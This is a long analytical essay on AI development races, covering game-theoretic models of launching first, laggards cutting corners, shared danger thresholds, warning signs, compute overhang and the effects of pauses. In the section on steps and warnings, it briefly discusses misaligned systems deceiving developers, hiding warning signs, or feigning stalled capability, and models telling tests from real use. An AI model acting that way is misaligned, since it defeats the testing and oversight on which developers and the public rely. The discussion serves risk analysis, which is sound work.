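The catastrophe term is the same in the payoffs from being first and being second, so it cancels when a player compares them. Being first is better than being second whenever *V* is above *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*π*), which does not depend on *D*. But launching is worth more than zero only when *V* is above (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/((1 − *S*)*π*), which rises with *D*. Tan calls the values of *V* between the two thresholds the "suicide region".

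With a launch cost of 10, an 80 percent chance of safety, a loss of 100 for each player in a catastrophe, and nothing for second place, the two thresholds are 12.5 and 37.5. Each player would rather launch first than come second if AGI is worth more than 12.5, but launching first has a positive expected payoff only if it is worth more than 37.5. If AGI is worth 20, the first player expects to lose 14 and the second 20, so each would rather go first. If the catastrophe loss were 1,000, they would expect to lose 194 and 200, so going first would still be better by 6. The upper threshold would rise to 262.5, so players would launch at an expected loss over a much wider range of AGI values.

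A jump that makes second place worthless can start this kind of race. Suppose AGI is still worth 20 and the second player gets a quarter of the value. The first player then expects to lose 18 and the second only 16, so neither wants to go first. If the second player's share falls to zero, both want to go first.

Tan compares going first only with going second, as if one of the players were certain to launch. In the example, neither player loses anything if both hold back, but a player that launches first loses 14. A player that trusted its rival to wait would therefore do better by waiting too. There are two stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on what each player expects the other to do. Tan discusses a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint is stable if the loss from a catastrophe is larger than the advantage of going first, but replies that their model describes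 the time before the race starts, when players can still choose whether to cooperate.

The model also can't show whether surprise encourages waiting. It includes random changes in the value of AGI, but the thresholds depend only on the value at launch, so they would be the same whether progress was smooth, volatile or full of jumps. Firms in Weeds's model sometimes wait because they compare launching with a future in which neither has launched yet, a comparison this model leaves out.

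### How fear of careless rivals speeds up careful labs

Tan adds another reason to hurry. A lab may think that its own system would be safer than its rival's. Going first then has an extra benefit, which the paper calls the "saviour premium" and calculates as

*D* × (own chance of safety − rival's chance of safety).

In the example, suppose a lab gives its own system an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's 70 percent. The premium is 10, equal to the cost of launching, so the lab would rather go first even if AGI were worth almost nothing to it. If the catastrophe cost 1,000, a difference of one percentage point would have the same effect. The labs most worried about catastrophe would then have the strongest motive to launch first. Two labs could each believe their own system is the safer one, although at most one can be right.

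Tan says that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all justified their speed in roughly these terms. These statements are weak evidence of what drives the companies, because people have an incentive to explain their ambitions this way.

Believing that progress is unpredictable can strengthen this motive. If labs can see who is close to AGI, a careful lab can watch a few known rivals and slow down when those rivals are far behind or seem careful. If any small group could suddenly build AGI, the lab can't be reassured this way and has to consider the least careful group that might succeed. Warning people that progress is unpredictable, in order to make them cautious, may therefore lead the careful ones to hurry.

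How much a lab should hurry depends on how likely an unknown group is to succeed soon. Suppose the lab cares only about avoiding catastrophe. Its system has an 80 percent chance of being safe, and each extra month of safety research would add 0.6 percentage points. The unknown group's system would have a 50 percent chance of being safe. Waiting a month is then worthwhile unless the group has more than a 2 percent chance of succeeding in that month, or roughly one in five over a year. A lab that thinks such a surprise is possible but unlikely should keep working on safety.

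The calculation also assumes that the careful lab's success would stop the other group. If the group could still build its dangerous system afterward, arriving first would achieve much less.

### When a laggard gambles

A lab that is behind may also act now instead of quitting or waiting. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models two states that choose in each period between using a risky technology now and waiting until they understand it better. Their knowledge grows at random, so the state that is behind may catch up. A state that doesn't wait can use a powerful version that it barely understands or a weaker, safer one.

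What the laggard does depends on enmity and the size of the gap. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard is very far behind, it does not use a risky version unless it catches up. If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly close, it cuts corners, which may push the leader to take more risks too. The draft's analogy is a footrace in which officials may catch cheats. Runners who are level have a fair chance of winning honestly and runners far behind have no hope, so those a little way back are the most likely to take a shortcut.

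In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the closest races are the most dangerous. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, however, a lagging lab that catches up can make a hostile race safer, because it no longer needs to gamble.

Unpredictable progress could make a lab that has fallen behind less likely to gamble, because it could still win while playing safe. In an invented example, a lab gets 100 for winning, 25 for coming second and nothing after a disaster. Gambling has a 25 percent chance of causing a disaster. If progress is predictable, the lab is certain to come second if it plays safe, so it expects 25. If it gambles, it has an even chance of winning provided there is no disaster. Gambling is therefore worth about 47 on average, so the lab gambles. If progress is unpredictable, the lab might have a 35 percent chance of winning by playing safe, and a 55 percent chance by gambling if there is no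 disaster. It then expects about 51 from playing safe and 50 from gambling, so it plays safe.

A surprise that keeps a lagging lab from quitting may therefore also keep it from gambling. The effect on quitting matters most for labs that would otherwise have dropped out, and the effect on gambling matters most for labs that would have stayed in regardless. The leading AI companies look more like the latter.

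The draft also warns safety researchers that making a technology somewhat safer can raise the total risk, because states may then use a more dangerous version than they would have otherwise. Once the technology is safe enough, further safety improvements always reduce the risk.

### An experiment with people who could fall behind

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, provides direct evidence on how people behave when they are losing. Its main analysis covers 2,888 choices by 338 of the 471 people recruited online to play a game in pairs. In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development at the same time. The unsafe choice moved a player half a step further than the safe one and paid slightly more. The game lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player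 who had gone further won 100 units of experimental money, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

Unsafe choices also built up a private risk that the winner would suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe. The maximum was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The loser faced no such risk.

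Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and people's general taste for risk, measured with a choice between gambles, to predict unsafe play. The data supported neither prediction. Players in both the 60 and 90 percent groups chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time. The researchers added the 10 percent group after seeing how people had behaved, and its members chose unsafe development 64 percent of the time.

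The finding in the paper's title comes from an exploratory analysis. When both players had just played safe, being one step behind instead of level raised a player's odds of choosing unsafe by about a third, which would turn a 50 percent chance into 57 percent. The result is only just significant (*p* = 0.048) when the analysis also accounts for each player's first choice, and not significant (*p* = 0.113) when it doesn't.

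The pattern also depends on what the players had just done. If a player had just played unsafe, the estimates reverse, and being ahead goes with slightly more unsafe play. An analysis that ignores these combinations finds no clear effect of falling behind, and its estimates also lean slightly toward more unsafe play by the leader. The paper's title therefore overstates its evidence.

The maximum risk may have made so little difference because the player who is ahead always wins, which makes even one unsafe choice very profitable in both groups. Suppose a game lasts nine rounds. If both players always play safe, they tie and each earns 59 units. If one of them plays unsafe just once, that player wins the whole prize, with a setback risk of only 10 percent when the maximum is 90 percent. That player's expected earnings rise to about 99 units, or 103 when the maximum is 60 percent.

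Only the timing of the game's end was left to chance in the experiment, so a player half a step behind knew that one unsafe choice could close the gap if the rival played safe. The experiment therefore shows how people behave when progress is predictable and small leads are decisive, the conditions that make Armstrong and colleagues' race so dangerous. To test whether unpredictable progress makes people more careful, the researchers would have to make the length of each step partly random.

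## Stopping before a danger nobody can locate

Developers that won't slow down and let a rival win may still stop if they all think a catastrophe is close. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

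Even competitors willing to stop would have to decide where. AI may have a danger threshold, a level of capability beyond which a catastrophe happens, but nobody can locate it in advance. How well competitors can stop short of it depends on how much they can see of each other and of the danger. Whether progress is smooth or jumpy affects both.

### When firms see each other stop

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose technology advances smoothly at a fixed speed. Each firm can stop at any moment but can't restart. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. The risk of disaster depends on the more advanced firm's technology and disappears once both firms have stopped. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good.

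Going slightly further raises a firm's future profits by some percentage but puts all of them at risk. If its rival's technology stayed where it was, the firm should stop at the first level *x* where

∂ log *π*/∂*x* ≤ *λ*(*x*).

The left side is the proportional gain in profit *π* from a little more technology, and *λ*(*x*) is the hazard. If a firm's rival has no technology, this condition gives the level at which a monopolist would stop. If the rival has the same technology as the firm and stays at that level, the condition gives a higher stopping level, the frozen-rival limit. If the firms see each other's decisions immediately, the leading firm always stops between these two levels.

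Neither firm passes the upper limit. Once both have reached it, either would lose by going on, even if its rival never moved again. So if one stops, the other stops too. Both firms know this, so each knows it can end the danger by stopping.

In one of the paper's examples, each firm earns a share of a prize that grows at a rate of 0.3 per unit of its own technology. The number *γ* sets how sharply that share depends on having a lead. The hazard starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4 per unit. Solving the condition for three values of *γ* gives these results.

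| Reward for a lead (*γ*) | Monopolist stops at | Risk of disaster by then | Frozen-rival limit | Risk of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 22% | 1.0 | 22% |
| 1 | 1.9 | 44% | 3.5 | 78% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 36% | 4.7 | 94% |

The firms do stop, but only when going further is no longer profitable, and by then a disaster may be more likely than not. They consider only their own lost profits, and would stop sooner if they also cared about everyone else's losses. A jump that makes a lead more valuable would raise *γ* and push the upper limit further out.

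The upper limit also depends on the danger ending when the firms stop. Fudenberg and Koh analyze a version in which the danger persists at the level the firms have reached. Stopping then only prevents the hazard from rising further, so a firm stops only if the hazard is rising fast. With the numbers in the middle row, it never rises fast enough, and the upper limit disappears. This version fits an AI system that remains dangerous after its developer stops improving it, for example because anyone can download it.

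### Late news and rivals that never stop

If firms learn only after a delay that a rival has stopped, each would rather stop second. The firm that stops first loses customers to its rival while its own technology stands still, and the hazard continues until the rival notices.

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a constant hazard of 1, so a disaster would arrive after one unit of time on average if the firms kept going. Profits grow at a rate of 0.5 with a firm's own technology and shrink at a rate of 0.25 with its rival's, and the firms discount the future at a rate of 0.1. Both firms would stop immediately if each could see the other stop. Racing forever becomes an equilibrium if news of a stop takes more than 15 units of time to arrive on average. This threshold is very long compared with the time to disaster because the firms value a safe future highly. If they discounted the future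 ten times as heavily, a delay of 1.5 units would be enough. With faster news, every equilibrium ends with both firms stopping, and they overshoot the frozen-rival limit by an amount that shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

A firm may also fear that its rival will never stop, whatever it sees. Suppose the average delay in the same example is two units. If each firm thinks there is less than about a 9 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop, the only equilibrium is to race until disaster. Between 9 and 17 percent, stopping together and racing forever are both equilibria. Above 17 percent, two willing firms probably won't race forever. If each thinks the chance is 50 percent, the probability that two willing firms race forever is at most about 4 percent.

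This requires little trust, but the result covers only races in which both firms really are willing to stop. If each firm independently has a 50 percent chance of being willing, at least one will never stop in three out of four races, and the disaster then happens anyway. The risk grows with the number of competitors. Even if five labs were each 90 percent likely to be willing to stop, there would be a 41 percent chance that at least one was not.

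Learning sooner that a rival has stopped doesn't always help. If each firm thinks there is about an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop, the two can still stop together when the average delay in learning of a stop is longer than 2.3 units. When the delay is between 2.3 and 0.56 units, they always race to disaster, because continuing for a while to check that the rival has stopped now carries little risk. Stopping first and letting the rival follow becomes worthwhile only when the delay is below 0.56 units.

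### If the advance is not smooth

The firms in *Racing to Ruin* can stop at any level because their technology passes through every level as it advances. If progress came in leaps, a firm could only decide whether to take the next leap.

Suppose both firms are at level 2.5 in the middle row of the table, and one firm's next project would take it exactly one unit further. If its rival did not advance, the firm's profits would almost double, and it would have a 51 percent chance of avoiding disaster. Its expected profit would rise by about 1 percent, so it would go ahead. Now suppose the project would produce either nothing or an advance of two units, with equal probability. The average advance is the same, but the hazard rises with each unit, so an advance of two units carries two and a half times the danger of one. The firm's expected profit would fall by about 20 percent, so it would stop.

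A firm that knows its progress is erratic therefore has a reason to stop earlier, which supports the claim that unpredictable progress makes a race safer. This reason would apply even to a firm with no rivals, but only if the firm expects surprises. If it starts a project expecting one unit of progress and gets three, its chance of avoiding disaster is about 4 percent, and it can't reconsider partway.

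Leaps also make it harder to trust a rival that has stopped, because a firm that breaks an understanding by making a leap gains its whole lead before the other can respond. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* similarly predicts that checks on AGI research would slow development but make the final "breakout" stage of the race less stable.

A jump can also keep firms from pausing. In Fudenberg and Koh's later model, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm can restart after a pause, but capabilities above the safety threshold remain dangerous until safety research catches up. If two equally advanced firms are slightly above the threshold, both can do well by waiting. If they are far above it, waiting would take too long, and they race on. A jump that takes both far above the threshold could therefore make them race when they would otherwise have paused.

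The table applies the model's formulas to an invented case. Each firm discounts the future at 10 percent a year, and a year of full-speed progress raises its profits by 6.7 percent and lowers its rival's by 3.3 percent. Safety research advances half as fast as capabilities can, and the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold. These rates are in the same proportions as those in one of the paper's illustrations.

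| Yearly hazard above the safety threshold | Largest jump after which level firms still pause | Longest delay in seeing a rival's progress at which they keep to a safe pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None |
| 2% | 0.6 years of progress | 2.6 years |
| 3% | 1.9 years of progress | 18 years |
| 5% | 3.4 years of progress | Any |

If the firms think the danger is moderate, a jump equal to seven months of progress is enough to end their restraint. The delays are much easier to tolerate, so the weeks or months for which companies keep new models internal would matter only if the danger was barely large enough to make the firms careful. Both columns are sensitive to the inputs, though. If AI profits grew much faster than assumed here, waiting would be more expensive and a smaller jump would end the firms' restraint.

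### Steps and warnings

So far, the firms have known how the hazard changes but have received no signs of the danger. Without signs, the risk of covering a given distance doesn't depend on the size of the steps. Suppose the danger threshold is exponentially distributed with a rate of 0.1, so each unit of progress has about a 9.5 percent chance of crossing it if no earlier unit has. Covering five units in one leap carries a risk of 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39 percent. Covering them in five steps carries the same risk, since the chance of surviving all five is 0.905^5, or 61 percent.

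Small steps can reduce the risk if warning signs appear before the threshold. Suppose the signs appear only within a distance *w* below it, and progress moves in steps of size *D*. If *D* is no larger than *w*, at least one step must land in the warning zone. If *D* is larger and the steps fall at random positions relative to the threshold, one lands in the zone with probability *w*/*D*. With *w* = 1 and *D* = 4, that is 25 percent, so three times out of four the labs cross the threshold without seeing any sign of danger.

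Real signs would also be unreliable, so the last column of the table shows the results if each landing in a zone of width 1 has only a 50 percent chance of producing a sign that anyone notices.

| Step size | Chance of landing in the warning zone | Chance of noticing a sign |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100% | 94% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 25% | 13% |

With steps of 0.25, labs get four chances to notice a warning sign. If they always stopped when they noticed one, they could cover ten units with a risk of about 4 percent, compared with 39 percent for five units without warnings. This is a large benefit of gradual progress that unpredictability does not provide.

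*Continuity Assumptions*, an online essay, describes what such signs might look like. If abilities rise continuously, some systems will be somewhat deceptive but bad at it. Researchers could catch them, test safety methods on them and use them to convince people who doubted the danger. Developers could also regularly test their models for deception during training, and slow down or halt when a critical ability started rising steeply. If ability skips this stage, researchers can't study such a system, and the first deceptive model is one that can fool its developers.

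According to the essay, gradual progress isn't enough for safety, because people might align each system and still end up powerless in a world they no longer understand.

One commenter imagined a new algorithm that went from the level of a preschooler to superintelligence in 24 hours. Its progress would be continuous, but the continuity wouldn't help anyone. The author replied that the developer would still be choosing to continue training, and that sensible oversight could stop it, especially if an earlier small disaster had shown people the danger. The commenter expected a takeoff of a year or two in practice, and thought competition would rule out a pause. Another commenter pointed out that a misaligned system might pretend to have stopped improving at about human level until it was much stronger.

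To add the first objection to the step-size example, suppose a lab advances half a unit a month and needs six months to notice a sign, agree on what it means and stop. It advances three units in that time, so signs that appear only one unit before the threshold come too late, however small the lab's steps are. Speed can therefore have the same effect as jumps. Deception is a different problem, because it makes the signs less reliable just as the danger approaches. Landing in the warning zone more often helps little if the system being tested can hide the sign every time.

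### Uncertain thresholds in the laboratory

Climate researchers have studied whether people cooperate to avoid a threshold they can't locate. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, note that climate negotiations usually look like a prisoners' dilemma, in which countries would be better off if they all cut emissions but each is tempted not to. A dangerous threshold can change this, because a country that does too little may bring disaster on itself.

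In a later paper, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg predicted that groups would cooperate if uncertainty about the threshold was below a certain level and fail if it was above it. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) describe the experiment in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. Each of ten players could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each player. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold number, every player lost €15. Players could propose a group target and pledge their own contribution beforehand, but neither was binding.

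Uncertainty about the threshold weakens each player's incentive to buy chips. A player who doesn't buy a €1 chip saves €0.95, because the chip would have paid back €0.05. If the threshold is known to be 150 and the group is about to reach exactly 150, not buying the chip costs the player €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one chip changes the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the player, less than the €0.95 saved.

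| Threshold (chips) | Player's expected loss from withholding one €1 chip | Groups that avoided disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 80% |
| 145–155 | €1.50 | 40% |
| 140–160 | €0.75 | 0% |
| 135–165 | €0.50 | 0% |
| 100–200 | €0.15 | 0% |

Buying the chip is worth €0.95 only if the range is narrower than about 16 chips, and no group avoided disaster with a wider range. Cooperation could collapse even if players cared just as much about the disaster, because each of them had less effect on whether it happened. A firm keeps racing for the same reason when it thinks its own speed adds little to the danger.

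Hurlstone and colleagues tested whether a warning could repair the damage. Players in groups of six started with $40 each and could pay into a shared account over ten rounds. If the account fell short of a threshold, each player lost 90 percent of what they had left. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. Others knew only that it was between $0 and $240, and some of these groups unexpectedly received better information halfway through.

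| Information | Average group contribution | Groups that reached $120 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold known to be $120 | $119 | 90% |
| $0–240 throughout | $101 | 30% |
| Narrowed to $84–156 in round 6 | $109 | 40% |
| Narrowed to $108–132 in round 6 | $124 | 70% |

The precise warning significantly raised contributions in the second half of the game compared with no warning, but the vague one did not. The precise warning also more than doubled the share of groups that reached $120. There were only ten groups for each kind of information, though, so that difference could be due to chance. Even after the precise warning, just 20 percent of groups paid the $132 that would have made them completely safe.

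For AI, an earlier warning is easier to catch but locates the danger less precisely. If signs appear four units before the threshold, labs advancing in steps of four units will always land in the warning zone, but they will then know only that the threshold is somewhere in the next four units. If signs appear a quarter of a unit before it, they are precise enough to persuade competitors to stop, but steps of four units will miss them 94 percent of the time. Smaller steps ease this conflict because they can catch narrow warning zones as well as wide ones.

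### Users of a shared resource

An unknown threshold can also restrain people. *Threatening thresholds* (Diekert, 2017) models several users of a shared resource, such as a freshwater reservoir that refills every year. If together they take too much, saltwater enters and ruins the reservoir for good. Nobody knows how much is too much, but everyone knows the amount they have used so far is safe.

If the amount of water known to be safe is valuable enough, it is an equilibrium for everyone to keep taking that amount forever. If it isn't, they can increase their use once and, if the reservoir survives, stay at the new level. They do this in a single step because splitting it up wouldn't make it safer and would delay the extra water. Another equilibrium is for everyone to take as much as possible because they expect the others to.

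In Diekert's numerical example, the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere up to the reservoir's full capacity, and five users value each year 80 percent as much as the year before. If they already use more than 53 percent of the capacity, the cautious equilibrium is to stay where they are. If they use 30 percent, they go to 62.5 percent in one step, with a 46 percent chance of ruining the reservoir. Someone deciding for all five would go only to 39 percent, with a 13 percent chance of ruining it.

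Diekert shows that users take less risk overall if something limits how far they can go at once. If the five users can raise their total use by at most five percentage points a year, they stop at about 54 percent, and their total risk falls from 46 to 35 percent. They stop earlier even without warnings, because each successful step gives them more to lose and they reconsider before the next one. In the earlier calculation, steps made no difference without warnings because the labs were going to cover five units whatever happened. If competitors can change their minds along the way, gradual progress helps them even when they learn nothing about where the danger is.

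Small steps are also better if the harm increases with the size of the overshoot past the threshold. A four-unit leap that crosses the threshold overshoots it by about two units on average, while a one-unit step that crosses it overshoots by about half a unit. Diekert finds that users will take several steps voluntarily only if the harm depends strongly enough on the overshoot.

### Which evidence fits AI better

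Diekert's result seems to contradict the laboratory games, but the two situations differ. In the games, the disaster happens unless players pay to prevent it, and they play only once. The reservoir's users are safe unless they take more, and they benefit from restraint every year. Diekert argues that the sharp difference between known and unknown thresholds in one-time games doesn't hold when people interact over time.

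AI is closer to the reservoir in this respect. Existing systems have not caused a global catastrophe, and making much stronger ones takes deliberate, expensive work. If every lab stopped, the known danger would mostly stop growing. However, systems already in use could still turn out to be dangerous, and a buildup of unused computing power could make the next step larger.

But a lab gives up more by staying put than the reservoir's users do. The users all receive equal shares of the safe amount, and one user's water doesn't lose value because another took more last year. A lab that stops while a rival goes on loses customers and staff, and perhaps the race. This makes stopping more like buying a €1 chip and the aggressive equilibrium more likely. Diekert's cautious equilibrium is also a theoretical result, whereas the climate games show what people did. Diekert cites an experiment by Bochet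 and colleagues in which participants facing an uncertain limit failed to settle on the cautious outcome, although it is unclear whether they could communicate.

The models of climate cooperation and shared resources treat every participant alike, but labs in a race don't all add equally to the danger. If there is one danger threshold for everyone, a lab that is behind can safely advance as far as the leader has already gone, and only the labs at the front can cross the threshold first. A leader considering a large step therefore can't dismiss its own contribution to the danger as tiny, as a player with one chip among 150 can. It is more like the firms in *Racing to Ruin*, which would stop together if each could count on the other. This holds only while the front group is small and similarly careful. If a careless lab could cause a catastrophe at a level that a careful one had passed safely,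 followers would be dangerous too, and the leader's restraint would protect much less.

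## Unused computing power and sudden jumps with scale

An overhang is computing power or know-how that exists but nobody uses yet, so progress can leap once somebody does. If competing labs agreed to stop short of a danger, an overhang could grow because chip factories would keep running. Opponents of a pause in AI development often cite this. Competitors can watch an overhang build up and plan for the leap, so it may not surprise them.

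### How an overhang builds up

Suppose every leading lab stops training stronger models for a year but keeps serving customers. Demand keeps growing, so the labs keep buying chips. When the year ends, they can move many of those chips back to research at once.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calculates how much faster a lab could do research after a pause. In the model, a lab's computing power doubles every six months whether or not the lab is pausing, so it quadruples during a 12-month pause. Extra experiments bring diminishing returns, and Gan assumes that research speed grows with the square root of computing power. The lab can therefore do research twice as fast after a 12-month pause as before it. After a two-year pause, it would have 16 times the computing power and do research four times as fast.

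Gan again uses the AI Futures Project's scenario, in which a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months. If the labs pause for a year at the start and then put half of their computing power back into research, the takeoff lasts only about 11 months. They start it twice as fast as they would have without the pause and are still 35 percent faster at the end. The last milestone arrives about five months late, so the labs make up nearly seven of the twelve months they paused.

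An overhang can also build up without any pause, while labs keep their chips busy with methods much less efficient than one somebody will eventually invent. If computing power doubles every six months, the 8-fold and 29-fold gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured for the transformer equal 18 and 29 months of growth. The more chips the labs have when somebody finds such a method, the bigger the jump.

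Zach Stein-Perlman's *Cruxes for overhang*, published by AI Impacts, adds two conditions for a leap in AI progress after a restriction on computing power. The restriction has to end suddenly, or somebody has to evade it, and progress has to be able to return to roughly where it would have been without the restriction. If regulators lifted the restriction in stages, labs would use up the overhang in stages too.

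If a pause has a fixed end date, every lab knows when it will end and can estimate how many chips its rivals have. The jump that follows is large but expected, so the argument that surprise calms a race doesn't apply. The shorter takeoff may also make the race worse. In Gan's model of three racing labs, takeoffs of 9 or 12 months led the labs to put as much computing power into research as the model allows, and the 11-month takeoff after a pause falls between the two. By contrast, nobody knows who will find a missing method or when.

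### The case for using chips as they arrive

If labs use new chips as soon as they get them, no stock of unused chips builds up. Each model is then only somewhat stronger than the last, and people have time to learn from it. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI preferred a gradual transition for this kind of reason, and wrote that "a slower takeoff is easier to make safe". *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, an essay reconstructing the company's thinking, also attributes to it a preference for AGI arriving soon.

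Someone can consistently want both AGI soon and a slow takeoff, because reaching AGI sooner may leave less unused computing power, or overhang, to speed up later progress. If computing power doubles every six months and AGI arrives two years earlier, labs have a sixteenth as many chips to run it or train its successor, so progress after that point is more likely to be slow.

OpenAI didn't treat this as a reason to use every chip at all times. It wrote that the most advanced developers might eventually need to agree to limit how fast the computing power used to create new models grows, and that they would probably have to slow down together at critical moments.

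Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made a more careful version of the argument in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). It concerned agents, systems that give a language model a goal and have it work through the steps. Companies were then spending billions of dollars on bigger models. Christiano warned that if they spent only millions on agents, a small extra investment could later bring a very large improvement. He called this neglect "dry tinder" and argued that investing in agents earlier would use up the easy improvements while the models were still weak.

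Christiano guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow it by about half a day later, and considered anything from zero to 0.9 days reasonable. A later day is also worth more, perhaps twice as much, because safety researchers will have more dangerous systems to study and governments will be paying more attention. At these values, the half day gained later offsets the day lost now. At 0.9 days, the gain is almost twice the loss, and at zero there is no gain.

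Most of Christiano's post is about information, and its argument there is nearly the opposite of the idea that surprise makes competitors careful. Developers who underestimate their systems take too few precautions. For example, they may wrongly believe that a model can't tell a test from real use. Christiano thought that most of the risk over the following few years came from the possibility of AI taking people by surprise, and that the benefits of publishing what models can do would be five to ten times as large as the harm from speeding up AI progress.

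The two views concern different kinds of uncertainty, and unpredictable progress may well produce both. Labs have less reason to hurry if they don't know which project will succeed, but they also have less reason to test a finished model if they don't know how capable it is.

### Preparation time and the demand for chips

The first drawback of using chips quickly is that it leaves less time to prepare. Christiano concedes that faster progress on agents would attract more investment to AI generally and leave less time to react to its dangers. For that reason, he would hesitate to speed up agents deliberately to make AI safer.

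There is also a limit on how much time labs can win back. If every part of AI development moved one day faster, AI would arrive one day sooner and nothing would slow down later. A gain from using up an overhang in one area must therefore come with a loss in another. Christiano expects gains in neglected areas, such as agents in 2023, and losses in areas that already receive heavy investment. More and better chips are among the worst cases, because they speed up AI now and leave a larger stock of chips for later.

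This weakens the argument as a defense of what AI companies do. Buying up existing chips may slow later growth, since the next increase has to wait for new production and the one after that for new factories. But AI companies also pay for those factories. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* describes a similar trade-off, in which reducing an overhang in investment, hardware or software increases the others. In its model, when transformative AI is close, either raising investment or pausing improvements in software efficiency can make the fastest part of the takeoff much faster.

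The overhang calculation also assumes that chip production would continue at the same pace during a pause. AI is one of the largest markets for graphics chips and the only market for Google's specialized AI chips, so a pause that cut AI companies' revenue would also cut chip orders. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, investors tend to pay for more computing power in steps, checking the returns from each step before funding the next. If a year's pause stretched the doubling time from 6 months to 12, labs would end it with twice as much computing power instead of four times, and research would go 41 percent faster instead of 100 percent. With a doubling time of 24 months, the speedup would be 19 percent.

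The size of the overhang depends on what the pause forbids. One option from the AI Futures Project is to temporarily stop improving frontier models and use all computing power to serve customers. AI companies would still have products to sell and would still want chips, so this kind of pause would leave a larger overhang than a ban on AI products.

### Whether other technologies leaped after a pause

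In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger searched for precedents in 135 entries from a database of technology costs and production, the 21 case studies from the group's research on jumps, and several hundred graphs in all. Heninger was looking for steady growth, then a pause with an outside cause, then a rapid return to the old trend because an important input had kept improving.

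The closest match was the land speed record. It stopped rising in 1939 because of the Second World War, while engineers kept improving engines and developed jets for aircraft. Jet engines were hard for private buyers to get until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, which then rose extremely fast for two years but never quite returned to the prewar trend. Few people were working on the problem, and the most expensive record-breaking cars cost only tens of millions of dollars. With more money at stake, someone might have built a jet car earlier.

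Optical cables looked even more like an overhang, since their capacity stalled and then caught up with its old trend, but they stalled because the next generation needed three technical changes at once, where each earlier generation had needed one. American Prohibition was a clear case of a ban followed by a full repeal. Heninger couldn't find good data on production costs, but Americans drank less after the repeal than before Prohibition, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

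Heninger suggests several reasons why leaps after bans are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. American scientists halted all experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 and later resumed them under strict guidelines. A ban also drives away investors quickly and skilled people more slowly, and it reduces demand for the input that is supposed to keep improving.

These reasons apply mostly to long government bans. If a few rich companies agreed to stop for three months, they would keep their staff, customers and chip orders, but three months would add only 41 percent to their computing power and 19 percent to their research speed. A long pause would therefore probably leave less of an overhang than calculated, and a short one can't leave much. The greatest danger is a pause of a year or more that stops research while sales of AI products keep growing.

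Heninger was studying the effects of policy and excluded pauses with technical causes, so the review contains little about overhangs in know-how. AI has had at least one such overhang. Part of the 2026 wave of solved mathematical problems came from models that could have solved them earlier if anyone had asked. This overhang built up without any ban, while demand for AI was growing.

### What a year's pause does to the risk

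A faster takeoff after a pause isn't necessarily more dangerous. Gan divides the danger into state hazard, which comes from the models already in use and builds up month by month, and step hazard, which comes from training a stronger model that nobody understands yet and builds up with each gain in capability. In the scenario, each makes up half of the total danger.

Even if safety research achieves nothing, a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff lowers the probability of catastrophe in this calculation by 4.7 points, from 75 to about 70 percent. The pause exposes the world to a fairly weak model for an extra year, which adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard. But the overhang then lets the labs move faster through the more dangerous stages, which removes 0.201.

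A later pause means waiting with a more dangerous AI system. A pause that starts at month 12.8 of the takeoff leaves the risk unchanged, and any later start raises it. By then the labs have covered only about a third of the distance in capability, but each month of waiting is nearly ten times as dangerous as it was at the start. By the model's formulas, a pause at month 15 would raise the probability of catastrophe to about 83 percent.

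The table compares three ways of delaying AI development by a year. The last column shows the results under ten sets of assumptions about safety research, with each rule's settings adjusted to fit.

| Rule | Change in the probability of catastrophe if safety research achieves nothing | Range across ten sets of assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| A 12-month pause near the start | Falls 4.7 points | Falls 21 to 68 points (with research computing moved into safety) |
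| Research held to 7.7 percent of computing power | Rises 5.4 points | Falls 15 to 71 points (with a quarter of computing power going to safety) |
| AI research done only with models 21 months old | Rises 16.8 points | Rises up to 12 points or falls up to 36 |

Permanently limiting research prevents the labs from catching up, so they spend longer at every stage. The rule about old models is the worst of the three because it slows the takeoff most near the end, when the models in use are most dangerous. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) includes a lag of perhaps nine months among its options.

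### If danger rises faster than speed

The case for an early pause depends on an assumption about step hazard, which Gan makes proportional to speed. A lab that goes twice as fast faces twice the danger per month for half as many months, so the total danger of covering the same distance doesn't change.

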